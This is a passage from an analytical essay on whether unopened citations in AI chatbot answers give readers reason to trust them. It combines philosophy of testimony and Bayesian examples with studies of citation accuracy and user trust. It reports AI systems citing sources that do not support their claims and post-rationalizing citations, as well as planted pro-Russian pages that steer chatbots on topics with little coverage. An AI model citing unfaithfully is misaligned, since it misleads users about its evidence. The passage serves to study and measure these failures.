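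How much a reader can verify by opening a cited study depends on what she understands. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls a statement esoteric if a layperson has no way of knowing whether it is true, and exoteric if she may be able to find out. A patient can see that a study included people over seventy, but she usually can't tell whether the researchers used the right statistical test or how strongly their results support their conclusion. So if she opens the study, she no longer has to trust the system's report of it, but she still has to trust the researchers.

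Real sources can be harder to check than invented ones. Karnatak and colleagues point out that a lawyer can dismiss an invented court case as soon as she finds it does not exist. If the case is real but does not support the claim, she has to read it, work out whether the passage is part of the ruling or only a remark, and check that the case is still good law. A patient has a similar problem when the cited study is real but tested only one of her medicines.

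A patient who never opens the link in an AI system's answer has an opportunity to inspect the evidence, but she doesn't have the evidence itself. Similarly, a student who buys a chemistry textbook doesn't know any more chemistry until she reads it. The link is still worth having, because the patient can open it if she starts to doubt the answer. But the fact that she could check the answer is no reason to believe it now. It is easy to confuse with the claim that the answer would pass a check, which is a reason to believe it.

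### A chain of two reports

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system reports its source correctly 90% of the time and that the source is right 95% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the chance that the report is correct and the source is right is:

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, or 85.5%

The claim itself is true at least 85.5% of the time, and perhaps slightly more often, because a system can misreport a source and still make a true claim by chance. A reader who considers only the journal's reputation will overestimate this figure.

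Independence here means that the system misreports good sources exactly as often as bad ones. It might misreport bad ones more often, for instance if poor studies also tend to be confusingly written. With these figures, a lack of independence makes little difference. The chance that both links hold is 85% if the two errors never occur together, and 90% if the system misreports every source that is wrong. It would make a large difference if the links were less reliable. If each held only 60% of the time, the chance that both held could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

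If the reader opens the source and confirms that the system reported it correctly, she removes the risk of misreporting, leaving the source's own 95%. To raise that figure, she needs more reason to trust the source, which rereading the page won't give her. She may also need to know whether the finding applies to her. If it applied to people like her only 90% of the time, independently of the other risks, the original 85.5% would fall to about 77%.

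### Passing responsibility to a source

Suppose Ken tells you that the Blue Jays won last night's baseball game, and you repeat this to a friend who doubts it. You can reply that Ken said so and leave him to answer her doubts. If he was wrong, you can also blame him. Boyd (2022), in *Testimonial Epistemic Rights in Online Spaces*, uses this case to explain what philosophers call the right to pass the epistemic buck.

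Boyd contrasts it with a case in which an artist secretly fills a park with holograms of cherry blossom. A visitor who believes the trees are in bloom can blame the artist for causing her mistake, but not for doing "shoddy epistemic work" on her behalf, because she relied on her own eyes rather than on anything the artist told her.

Sanford Goldberg explains the right to pass the buck in terms of what people expect of rational beings. When you rely on Ken's word, you expect him to have met his responsibilities as a source, for example by watching the game or looking up the score. People do not expect this of instruments. So if a chatbot is an instrument, a patient cannot pass a challenge on to it. A citation may seem to solve this problem by naming people who can answer. When her sister asks how she knows the medicines are safe together, the patient can say that researchers at a university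 hospital found that they were.

But those researchers have to answer only for what they wrote. If they tested a single dose in young volunteers and the system turned this into a general "yes", they can fairly say that they never claimed that. The patient would then have nobody to answer her sister's question, unless the company behind the system accepted responsibility for the report. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that this kind of gap remains even if philosophers treat a chatbot as speaking on someone else's behalf. It concludes that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so either chatbots don't really speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility.

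Even when a reader can properly pass the buck, that may not make the claim any more likely to be true. The philosopher Benjamin McMyler defended a version of the assurance view in his 2011 book *Testimony, Trust, and Authority*, arguing that the speaker's acceptance of responsibility does give the reader a reason to believe. In a review, Hinchman notes that near the end of the book McMyler adds the condition that the speaker must actually be competent and reliable. Hinchman objects that this condition alone then makes the claim likely to be true.

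McMyler also holds that a hearer has no right to defer challenges to a liar, because the liar only pretends to accept responsibility. Hinchman finds this implausible, since a liar is still obliged to answer them even if she never will. If Hinchman is right, a hearer can have the right to defer challenges to a source that was not worth believing.

The right to pass the buck also doesn't favour one theory of testimony. Baker and Clark (2017) report in *Epistemic buck-passing and the interpersonal view of testimony* that Goldberg uses this right to argue that even reductionists can accept that testimony provides a unique kind of knowledge. Baker and Clark reply that a stronger version of the idea supports anti-reductionism.

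Citing an authority improves a reader's justification if the authority made the claim and is likely to be right about it, and if the reader has some reason to believe both. Otherwise, the citation may only help her decide whom to blame if the claim is wrong.

### How a novice can assess an authority

Suppose the system reported the study correctly, but a second study contradicts it. Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including qualifications), their interests and biases, and their track records.

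A novice who can't judge the arguments can still notice how the experts argue. If one expert has an answer to every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because the novice first draws a conclusion about the experts and then uses it to reach one about the matter in dispute. She has to be careful, since practised debaters can also seem well informed. If she doesn't open a cited link, she can't see how anyone argues. At most she sees the name of a journal or hospital, which she can treat like an expert's qualification if she knows how far to trust it.

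Financial interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A patient can look for a study's funding statement without knowing any pharmacology, but she has to open the study to do so.

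Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence of expertise. Novices can use one even if they can't judge an expert's answers at first, because a claim that only experts can assess now may become one that anyone can check later. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there that day can look up and see. Likewise, someone who knows nothing about engines can see that her car runs again after a mechanic repairs it. Once a novice has established that a few people are experts, she can also give some credit to those they train or recommend.

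This method works less well for drug interactions than for car repairs. A patient who takes two medicines and feels fine may have taken a safe combination, or she may have been lucky. She will also rarely know how the cited researchers' earlier findings turned out. Goldman calls the overall outlook for novices "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, and doubts that novices who try to work out which expert to believe will reliably reach a better justified judgment.

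### Why several sources may count as one

AI answers often cite several pages for the same claim, which a reader may take as agreement among experts. Goldman shows that agreement doesn't always add evidence, using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who has already heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more about the question by asking the followers.

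Goldman explains why with Bayes's rule, which says how much new evidence should change a person's confidence in a hypothesis. Suppose an expert, X, believes the hypothesis. The strength of this evidence is the probability that X would believe it if it were true, divided by the probability that X would believe it if it were false. If a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply that figure by:

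P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is false)

If Y always agrees with X, the probability that Y agrees is 1 whether X is right or wrong, so the factor is 1 and Y's agreement adds no support. The same is true if Y copies X only 40% of the time, as long as Y does so equally often whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement adds support only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. This could be because Y ran a separate experiment, or because Y examined X's reasons and would have rejected bad ones.

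To see how much difference this makes, suppose, with invented figures, that a leaflet describes 80% of safe pairs of medicines as safe, but also 20% of dangerous ones. A patient who starts with even odds and reads that her pair is safe should be 80% confident. The effect of a second source that agrees depends on where it got its information:

| Second source | Factor | Confidence that the pair is safe |
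|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80% |
| A website that copies the leaflet | 1 | 80% |
| A website that copies the leaflet but catches half of its false "safe" verdicts | 2 | 89% |
| A separate study, as accurate as the leaflet | 4 | 94% |

All three sources would look alike in a list of links. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people could treat experts as independent unless they had reason to think otherwise. Goldman replied that experts in the same field very often share an influence. Web pages are probably even less independent, because text is so easy to copy. A system that looks for support only after drafting its answer may also find five pages that agree with it, even if most of the evidence is against it.

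### A sign of care

Citations from human writers are often a sign of care. Finding a good source takes time, and a writer who invents one risks embarrassment or worse. Careful writers therefore tend to have better citations, so a reader can learn something about an author from a footnote even without checking it.

This works less well once everyone knows that citations impress readers. Goldman cites legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as there is among expert witnesses. Companies likewise have a reason to add citations to their systems' answers, because *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trust cited answers more. Software can add citations in moments, without the embarrassment that might deter a person from giving wrong ones.

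The signal is useful only if citations appear more often on right answers than on wrong ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of a system's answers are right, and that citations appear on 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. Bayes's rule is easiest to use with odds. The reader multiplies the odds she had before by the ratio of the two rates:

- Before she sees a citation, the odds that the answer is right are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1.
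- The citation multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. The new odds are about 4.2 to 1, a probability of about 81%.

An unopened citation has therefore raised her confidence by about one percentage point. Now suppose that the source proves supportive for 90% of cited right answers and 20% of cited wrong ones:

- If she opens it and finds support, she multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.20, or 4.5. They become 19 to 1, a probability of 95%.
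- If she finds no support, she multiplies them by 0.10 / 0.80, or 0.125. They become about 0.53 to 1, a probability of about 35%.

The same result is easy to see by counting 1,000 answers:

| Answers | Right | Wrong | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| With a citation | 760 | 180 | 81% |
| Cited, and the source supports the answer | 684 | 36 | 95% |
| Cited, and the source does not support it | 76 | 144 | 35% |
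| Without a citation | 40 | 20 | 67% |

In this example, a missing citation is much stronger evidence against an answer than a citation is for it. The source supports the answer in 720 of the 940 cited cases, or about 77%. The 81% chance that a cited answer is correct already takes into account both these cases and the 23% in which the source doesn't support the answer. So a reader has no reason to be more than 81% confident just because the source would probably support the answer. She can be more confident only if she opens the source and finds that it does.

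How the system produced the citation also matters. Goldman imagines someone resting in a parked car with her eyes closed while a man nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. She may reasonably believe him until she opens her eyes and sees that he is blindfolded. A reader who took a citation as a sign that the system had consulted the study is in a similar position if she learns that software added the citation afterwards.

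Karnatak and colleagues call it "misinformed deference" when people pay careful attention to signs of reliability that don't reflect it. A patient who believes only cited answers could be doing this. She is more careful than someone who believes everything, but her care does her little good if the system cites nearly everything.

### Whether it helps that others could check

Someone might defend relying on unopened citations by pointing out that scholars do it all the time. A historian does not follow up every footnote in a book she trusts, but other people could, and an author who invented sources would probably be found out. Perhaps a patient can rely on other people's ability to check in the same way.

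Boyd's account of social media shows how this might work. Members of a forum about space exploration know that their endorsements affect what others believe, so Boyd thinks they share responsibility for what the forum passes on, much as users of a communal library share responsibility for the state of its books. If a popular post turns out to be false, a reader can blame the members who endorsed it as well as its author.

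But forum members all see the same post, whereas the patient may be the only person who sees the chatbot's answer. Thousands of people might read the study cited in the answer without learning that the chatbot misreported it. If they find no fault with the study, that is a reason to trust the study but not the chatbot's report of it.

It is also not enough that people *could* check. Restaurant kitchens are no cleaner because inspectors could visit them, unless inspectors do visit some and close the dirty ones. For an unopened citation to gain from other people's checks, several things have to be true:

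- Somebody regularly checks answers of this kind against their sources, even if only a sample of them.
- The checkers can recognise a real source that does not support the claim, as well as an invented one.
- What they find leads the company to correct the system, or warns users, before the patient relies on the answer.

Views of testimony differ on whether the reader also has to know about the checks. If she does know, hearing of no problems gives her some evidence that the system's citations are good, since she would probably have heard if they were bad. If nobody were checking, she would hear nothing however bad they were.

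With the invented figures, an unopened citation barely raised the reader's confidence because 90% of wrong answers had one. Suppose the company used the checkers' findings to remove citations from half of those answers, so that only 45% of wrong answers had one. An unopened citation would then raise the odds that an answer was right from 4 to 1 to about 8.4 to 1, and the reader's confidence from 80% to about 89%. The company could instead use the findings to make the system right more often. That would be even better for the patient, but it would be a reason to trust the system's answers in general, including those without citations.

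### What the four views imply about an unopened citation

An anti-reductionist who thinks that the patient may believe the answer by default will say that she doesn't need the citation. Some anti-reductionists, including Burge, also accept what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the inheritance view, on which the evidence that justifies a speaker's belief also comes to justify the hearer's. On that view, an accurate report might pass on the researchers' evidence to her whether or not the system displays a link. A citation could still remove her default right to believe the answer. If the link's title mentioned veterinary medicine, she would have a reason for doubt without opening it. If the study reported that the combination was dangerous, Herbert would say that she keeps the right until she reads it, while Lackey would probably say that she ought to have looked.

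Fricker would say the patient should take the citation into account while monitoring the system. To do that, she needs to know what citations indicate about this system, just as she knows what it means when a doctor looks something up before answering. If the system's wrong answers have citations nearly as often as its right ones, the citation is hardly any evidence of competence and cannot make up for her knowing nothing else about the system. She may recognise a medicines regulator and have good reason to trust it, but she would still need a reason to think that the system had reported the regulator correctly.

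On Lackey's view, the source can help justify the patient's belief even if she never clicks the link, provided it made the answer more reliable. She cannot tell from the link whether it did. She also needs reasons of her own. For a newcomer, the citation might be enough to make the belief "not irrational", because she has learned from books and newspapers that people who cite sources are usually more careful. It would stop being enough once she found out that the system puts a citation on almost everything it writes.

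People who think that AI systems do not testify would regard the link as part of an instrument's output, like a number on a gauge. On this view, the patient needs to know how often cited answers are right, and whether uncited answers are right less often. The researchers do testify, but she has read only a machine's version of what they wrote. Sparrow and Flenady would add that the researchers accepted responsibility for their paper but not for the chatbot's summary, so someone else would have to accept responsibility for the summary.

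## How accurate AI citations are

The value of an unopened citation depends on how often the system's citations are right, and the examples so far have used invented figures for this. Researchers have measured some of the real ones. Their studies ask four different questions, and a system can do well on one and badly on another:

- Does the cited source exist?
- Does it support the claim?
- Did the answer depend on it?
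- Is the source itself any good?

AI companies release new models every few months, so most of these studies tested systems that their makers have since replaced. Results from 2025 or earlier are mainly useful for showing what can go wrong and how to test for it.

### Whether the source exists

Early chatbots answered from training alone and often invented references, as ChatGPT did for the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material that AI fabricated, mostly in cases where people represented themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The count comes from a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. The database covers fake citations and other invented content, so not every entry concerns a case that doesn't exist (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher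 tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The barrister Lee (2026) lists 76 confirmed or suspected cases in the UK alone in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*.

These totals don't measure how often a chatbot invents a case, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. That number has probably grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. The totals also partly measure human carelessness, because a fake citation only ends up in a filing when someone fails to look it up.

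Scientific papers are easier to study because researchers can count how many appeared. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a *Lancet* study by Topaz and colleagues, who examined about 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers:

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
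| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| Early 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The rate rose tenfold, but fabricated references are still rare. About one in 31,000 of the 125.6 million references in the papers Topaz and colleagues studied was fabricated. Zhao and colleagues estimated that about 147,000 invented references appeared in four collections of papers in 2025 alone. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is based on a count of the fabrications found and the second is an estimated total for a different set of papers.

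Computing researchers have found the same problem in their own field. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked every paper from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 cited at least one work that does not exist, and half of those came from the most recent conference. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) describes an investigation that found at least one AI hallucination in 60 of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers could still catch those errors before publication.

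Counts like these depend heavily on how strict the researchers are. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) hand-checked 464 suspicious references in computing-education papers and classified only 30 as fabricated. The number at the field's main conference still rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

All these studies looked at what people filed or published. A study of the links that AI systems produce is more useful to a patient who asks a chatbot about her medicines. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 100 research questions. Software tried to open each link and, if the link failed, looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. An old copy meant that the page had existed and gone offline. Otherwise, the page had probably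 never existed.

By this measure, the systems invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of their links. Deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% overall, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with search. But there were only two such agents. Google's invented 13.3% of its links and OpenAI's 3.5%. Google's agent produced nearly three times as many links, so the combined figure mostly reflects its rate.

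Rao and colleagues call their estimates conservative, partly because they left out links to sites that blocked their software. But the archive doesn't have every page, and a real page it missed would have counted as invented. The ten systems, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are out of date.

The study also tested a remedy that will probably remain useful after the study's figures are out of date. Three models corrected their own answers to 435 questions using a tool that checks whether a link works. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, though most of those in a sample turned out to work. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, kept proposing links that the tool had flagged as dead. So a company with a capable model can now remove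 nearly all dead links cheaply, but a working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the answer.

### Whether the source supports the claim

In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang tested four AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Human judges found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. A system could raise the second figure by citing only its easiest claims, but this would not help readers check the hard ones.

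In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Kevin Wu and colleagues tested whether the sources that language models cited supported their answers. Their software, SourceCheckup, used a language model to split answers to 800 medical questions into separate statements and compare each with its source. For each of the seven models, between 50% and 90% of answers contained something that the sources did not fully support. The sources cited by GPT-4o with web search, one of the better models, did not support about 30% of its individual statements. Doctors who independently assessed a sample reached similar results.

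Neither study covers current products, but both show that chatbots still made claims their sources didn't support after they began to search the web. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 130 research questions. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with links. Software matched the sentences with their links and fetched the pages. Another language model judged whether each page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand to calibrate it.

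These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

To check a citation about her two medicines, a patient would have to read the page closely enough to compare it with the sentence that cites it, because a real page on the right topic may not support the sentence. GPT-5.4's citations led to real, relevant pages about 94% of the time, but the pages supported the facts only 48% of the time. Newer models don't necessarily cite better, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored lower than their predecessors.

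The test was harsh in some ways. A page failed if it didn't mention a fact or if the judge was uncertain, so many of the sentences counted as unsupported may have been true. When a link came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the preceding sentences that had no link, even if the model had cited it only for the last one. A long report drawn from dozens of pages is also harder to cite correctly than a short answer about two medicines.

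Even so, the best model's 77% is well below the 90% in the earlier example of a chain of two reports. If a system's sources support its claims 77% of the time and are right 95% of the time, the chance that a source both supports the claim and is right is between 72% and 77%, no matter how the two kinds of error are related.

Onweller and colleagues found that two models' citations became less accurate when the models searched more. They let the models use their tools, such as web search, between 2 and 150 times per question. At 2 uses, the cited pages supported the models' claims about 80% of the time for both models. At 150, this fell to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17% for GPT-5.4, although the links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers think that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages. Alternatively, longer searches may lead models to make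 more detailed claims, which are harder to support. In either case, readers may be wrong to trust an answer more because the system consulted a hundred pages.

In early 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools text from 200 news articles and asked them to identify each article and its source. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*, the tools were wrong in more than 60% of 1,600 queries, and Perplexity, the most accurate, was wrong in 37%. Later that year, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers.

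The Next Web claims that the Tow Center's numbers "have not improved", citing a study of four chatbots that the company Forum AI released in May 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections in that study contained a factual error. But Forum AI asked the chatbots questions about the news, while the Tow Center asked its tools to trace articles. The new study can't show whether the tools have become better at tracing articles, so the 2025 figures should not be treated as current.

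States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* mentions an early 2026 study commissioned by *The New York Times*. The study found that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, frequently gave answers that their sources did not support.

### Whether the answer depended on the source

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, explain citation faithfulness with an example in which someone asks for the capital of Germany. The system retrieves one document saying that Berlin is the capital and another saying that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. If it took the answer from that document, the citation is faithful. But it may have learned the answer in training and cited the document because it matched, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalization*.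 The reader sees the same answer and citation either way. If the model had cited the nightlife document just because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation would also fail to support the answer.

On their definition, a citation is faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The document is among those the model retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document had a causal influence on the statement.

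An invented link fails the first condition because a model can't have retrieved a page that never existed, so Rao and colleagues' results are also indirect evidence about faithfulness. Every dead link from four older OpenAI models appeared to be invented, which suggests that those links didn't come from search results. But about 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent pointed to pages that had once existed, so the agent had probably found those pages by searching.

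To test the third condition, researchers have to change the documents and see how the system responds. They could edit a leaflet so that it describes two medicines as dangerous together instead of safe, then ask the system again whether the two are safe to combine. If it still answered "yes" and cited the leaflet, the leaflet could not have been its reason for that answer.

Wallat and colleagues ran a different test, based on the idea that adding an irrelevant document should not change a model's citations if its answer stays the same. They asked Command R+, a Cohere model designed to answer from documents, real questions that Wikipedia can answer. After the model had answered with citations, they took a short phrase that it had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again. The altered document contained the phrase but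 no information that would justify citing it.

How often the model cited the altered document depended on which document they had chosen:

- 12% of the time for a random document
- 57% for a document that the model had judged relevant but had not cited
- 55% for a document that it had cited for something else

So the model often seemed to cite sources whose words matched its answer, when it should have cited the sources the answer came from. In the medicines case, this would be like the system citing a leaflet about one of the medicines as evidence about taking both, because someone had added the words "safe together" to it.

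Wallat and colleagues overstate their result when they summarise it as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. The 57% is how often the model cited one kind of altered document, and a normal search rarely returns documents altered to fool the model. They also assume that the extra text did not change how the model arrived at its answer, which they acknowledge they did not verify. They tested one model from 2024, so the experiment shows that post-rationalization happens but not how common it is in current products.

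If a patient opens a cited leaflet and finds that it clearly supports the answer, it may not matter much to her whether the system used it. Faithfulness matters more if she doesn't open the link but takes its presence as a sign that the evidence shaped the answer. A system that would have said "yes" whatever it found is like Lackey's whale-watching promoter.

### Whether the source is any good

A page can be a poor source even when a system reports it accurately and relies on it completely. In a second test, Rao and colleagues asked three models questions from 32 academic and professional fields. Of GPT-5.1's links, 18.2% went to the discussion site Reddit, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A Reddit thread may be a good source on what a side effect feels like, but a patient checking whether two medicines are safe together would want a better one.

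Systems also overlook good sources that are easy to find. The States United Democracy Center examined nearly 1,000 AI answers to election questions from late 2025 and early 2026. Fewer than half of the answers directed voters to their state's official election website, which the Center considers the best source on how to vote.

The wording of a question can affect which sources an AI system cites. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers about 1.6 million citations in AI answers about the 2026 US elections. Reference sites such as Wikipedia normally made up 18% of citations, but this fell to 4% when questions repeated common attacks on a candidate. For those questions, local news rose to 31%, and partisan outlets also rose, but only to 8.3%. A patient who asks "Is it dangerous to take these together?" might likewise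 get different sources from one who asks "Can I take these together?"

Some of the pages that a search can return are written by AI. In June 2026, Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote on Techdirt about a site called News-USA Today, which had quoted at least five nonexistent EFF experts within two months. Richman links such quotes to publishers' use of AI to write news cheaply. The article doesn't show that any chatbot cited the site, but an AI system that retrieved one of these stories could report it accurately and still pass on an invented expert. Similarly, a system may cite a real scientific paper that relies partly on fabricated references.

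People also plant pages deliberately. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about false claims spread by Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites. In 56 of 450 responses, the chatbots linked to the network's stories. But when Alyukov and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots for *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, only 8% of responses referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually while warning that the claims were disputed. They concluded that chatbots used such sites mainly when little else was available on a topic. NewsGuard had chosen claims that the network was already spreading, which may explain much of the difference.

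Both tests are more than a year old, and there is little evidence about how planted pages affect current systems. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) still warns that hostile groups can influence chatbots on topics with few authoritative sources, which researchers call *data voids*. An unusual pair of medicines is often a data void. If only one page discusses the pair, that page may determine the chatbot's answer, and its author could be a company that sells one of the medicines.

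### How much accuracy varies by subject and interface

In Rao and colleagues' second test, the share of dead links ranged from 5.4% for business to 11.4% for theology. The differences between fields were larger for individual models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 4.0% dead links in mathematics but 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 5.3% in healthcare and medicine. A mathematician who had checked dozens of Claude's links could therefore have greatly underestimated the share of dead links it would give a patient.

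The accuracy of answers about voting can depend heavily on the chatbot. Gardner's organisation, the American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned a test of seven AI products before the November 2026 elections: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the wording was close to what voters type. In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained inaccurate or outdated information, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers contained such an error, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

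The products gave an average of about ten citations per answer across the whole project, so voters who received wrong answers probably saw many links. The test measured whether answers were right, not whether the cited pages supported them. Some errors may have come from pages that were accurate before a deadline changed. If a system correctly reports an outdated page, the citation supports the answer, but the voter can still miss the deadline.

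A model can also behave differently when a developer's program calls it than it does in the company's own app. The program may not let it search, for example, or may leave out the company's instructions about elections. Most voters use the app or website, so a test run through a developer's program may not show what they would see.

The products also did worse in Spanish in the voting test. The researchers asked some of the questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. The products refused, returned an error or gave no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. When they answered in Spanish and cited an official source, only 15% of those citations led to a page in Spanish, so a voter who reads only Spanish would have needed a translation to check most of them.

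## How citations change people's trust

Voters who get a wrong answer with ten links could notice that the links don't support it. Whether they do depends on whether they trust an answer because its citations are good or just because it has them. Researchers have tested this by giving people AI answers with good links, bad links or none.

### Valid citations, random citations and none

The evidence that people trust cited answers more comes from an experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*. In March 2024 they asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and software cut them to three sentences. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. Some participants' citations were the top Google results for the text of the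 answer, while others' were random links from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the Moon could come with a link about tax.

| Citations per answer | Average trust (1 to 10) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

Ding and colleagues found that citations raised trust by about 0.4 points, and that five citations raised it no more than one did. People trusted answers with random citations 0.27 points less than answers with valid ones, after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics. The study's weakest result is its conclusion that even random citations raise trust. By the study's figures, answers with random citations scored only about 0.13 points higher than answers with none, and ratings varied so much that this difference could easily be chance.

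Each citation appeared as a number, and participants had to hover the mouse over it to see the web address. Ding and colleagues counted hovering as checking, so some participants may have read only the address. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%), and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one. Participants tended to give lower ratings to the answers they checked, either because checking reduced their trust or because they checked answers they already doubted.

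Participants who checked random citations rated their trust in the answers at 7.55 on average, no higher than for answers without citations. Glancing at a link's address may therefore have been enough to cancel the trust the link added. But these participants did not trust the chatbot any less on later questions, whereas someone who caught a friend making up a reference would probably be more careful with the friend's next claim.

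### One bad link among good ones

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with 4,927 American adults. Everyone saw answers from Google's AI search to the same nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines. One group of 814 people saw the answers without references, another of 785 saw them with clickable references, and the rest saw other designs. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on seven-point scales, which Li and Aral combined into one trust score.

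References raised this score by 0.09 points, an effect that is small but probably real. When Li and Aral shuffled participants between groups at random 500 times, they got an effect that large only about 3% of the time. For comparison, highlighting uncertain claims in colour lowered trust by 0.16 points. References had no significant effect on trust in the answer to the vaccine question, the closest of the nine to a question about medicines.

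Li and Aral also replaced one link with a bad one in some of the answers to seven of the nine questions. They left out the other two because Google's answers to them were already faulty. Its answer on fighting inflation, for instance, cited an article about fighting deflation. Trust was 0.02 points lower when an answer contained a bad link, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust whether or not they are valid.

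Yet people who saw references seemed to look at the answers more closely. They spent about six seconds longer on each question and made an extra click on about one page in three. The extra clicks may not have been on the links, because Li and Aral counted every click on the page, and participants also had to fill in six rating scales there. Participants spent the longest on the first question, so they had the best chance of noticing a bad link there, but a bad link in the first answer made no detectable difference to their trust either.

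### Why bad links mattered in only one of the studies

Ding and colleagues made every link random, whereas Li and Aral changed only one link per answer. In five of the seven altered answers, the changed link was broken, which participants could discover only by clicking it. An answer with one dead link among several good ones is still fairly well supported, so a participant who found the dead link could reasonably have kept trusting the answer. Li and Aral's result is therefore weak evidence of how people would react if all the links were bad.

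Ding's participants also had an easier task. They had chosen the questions themselves, so they probably knew enough to recognise an irrelevant web address, and they could see the address by moving the mouse.

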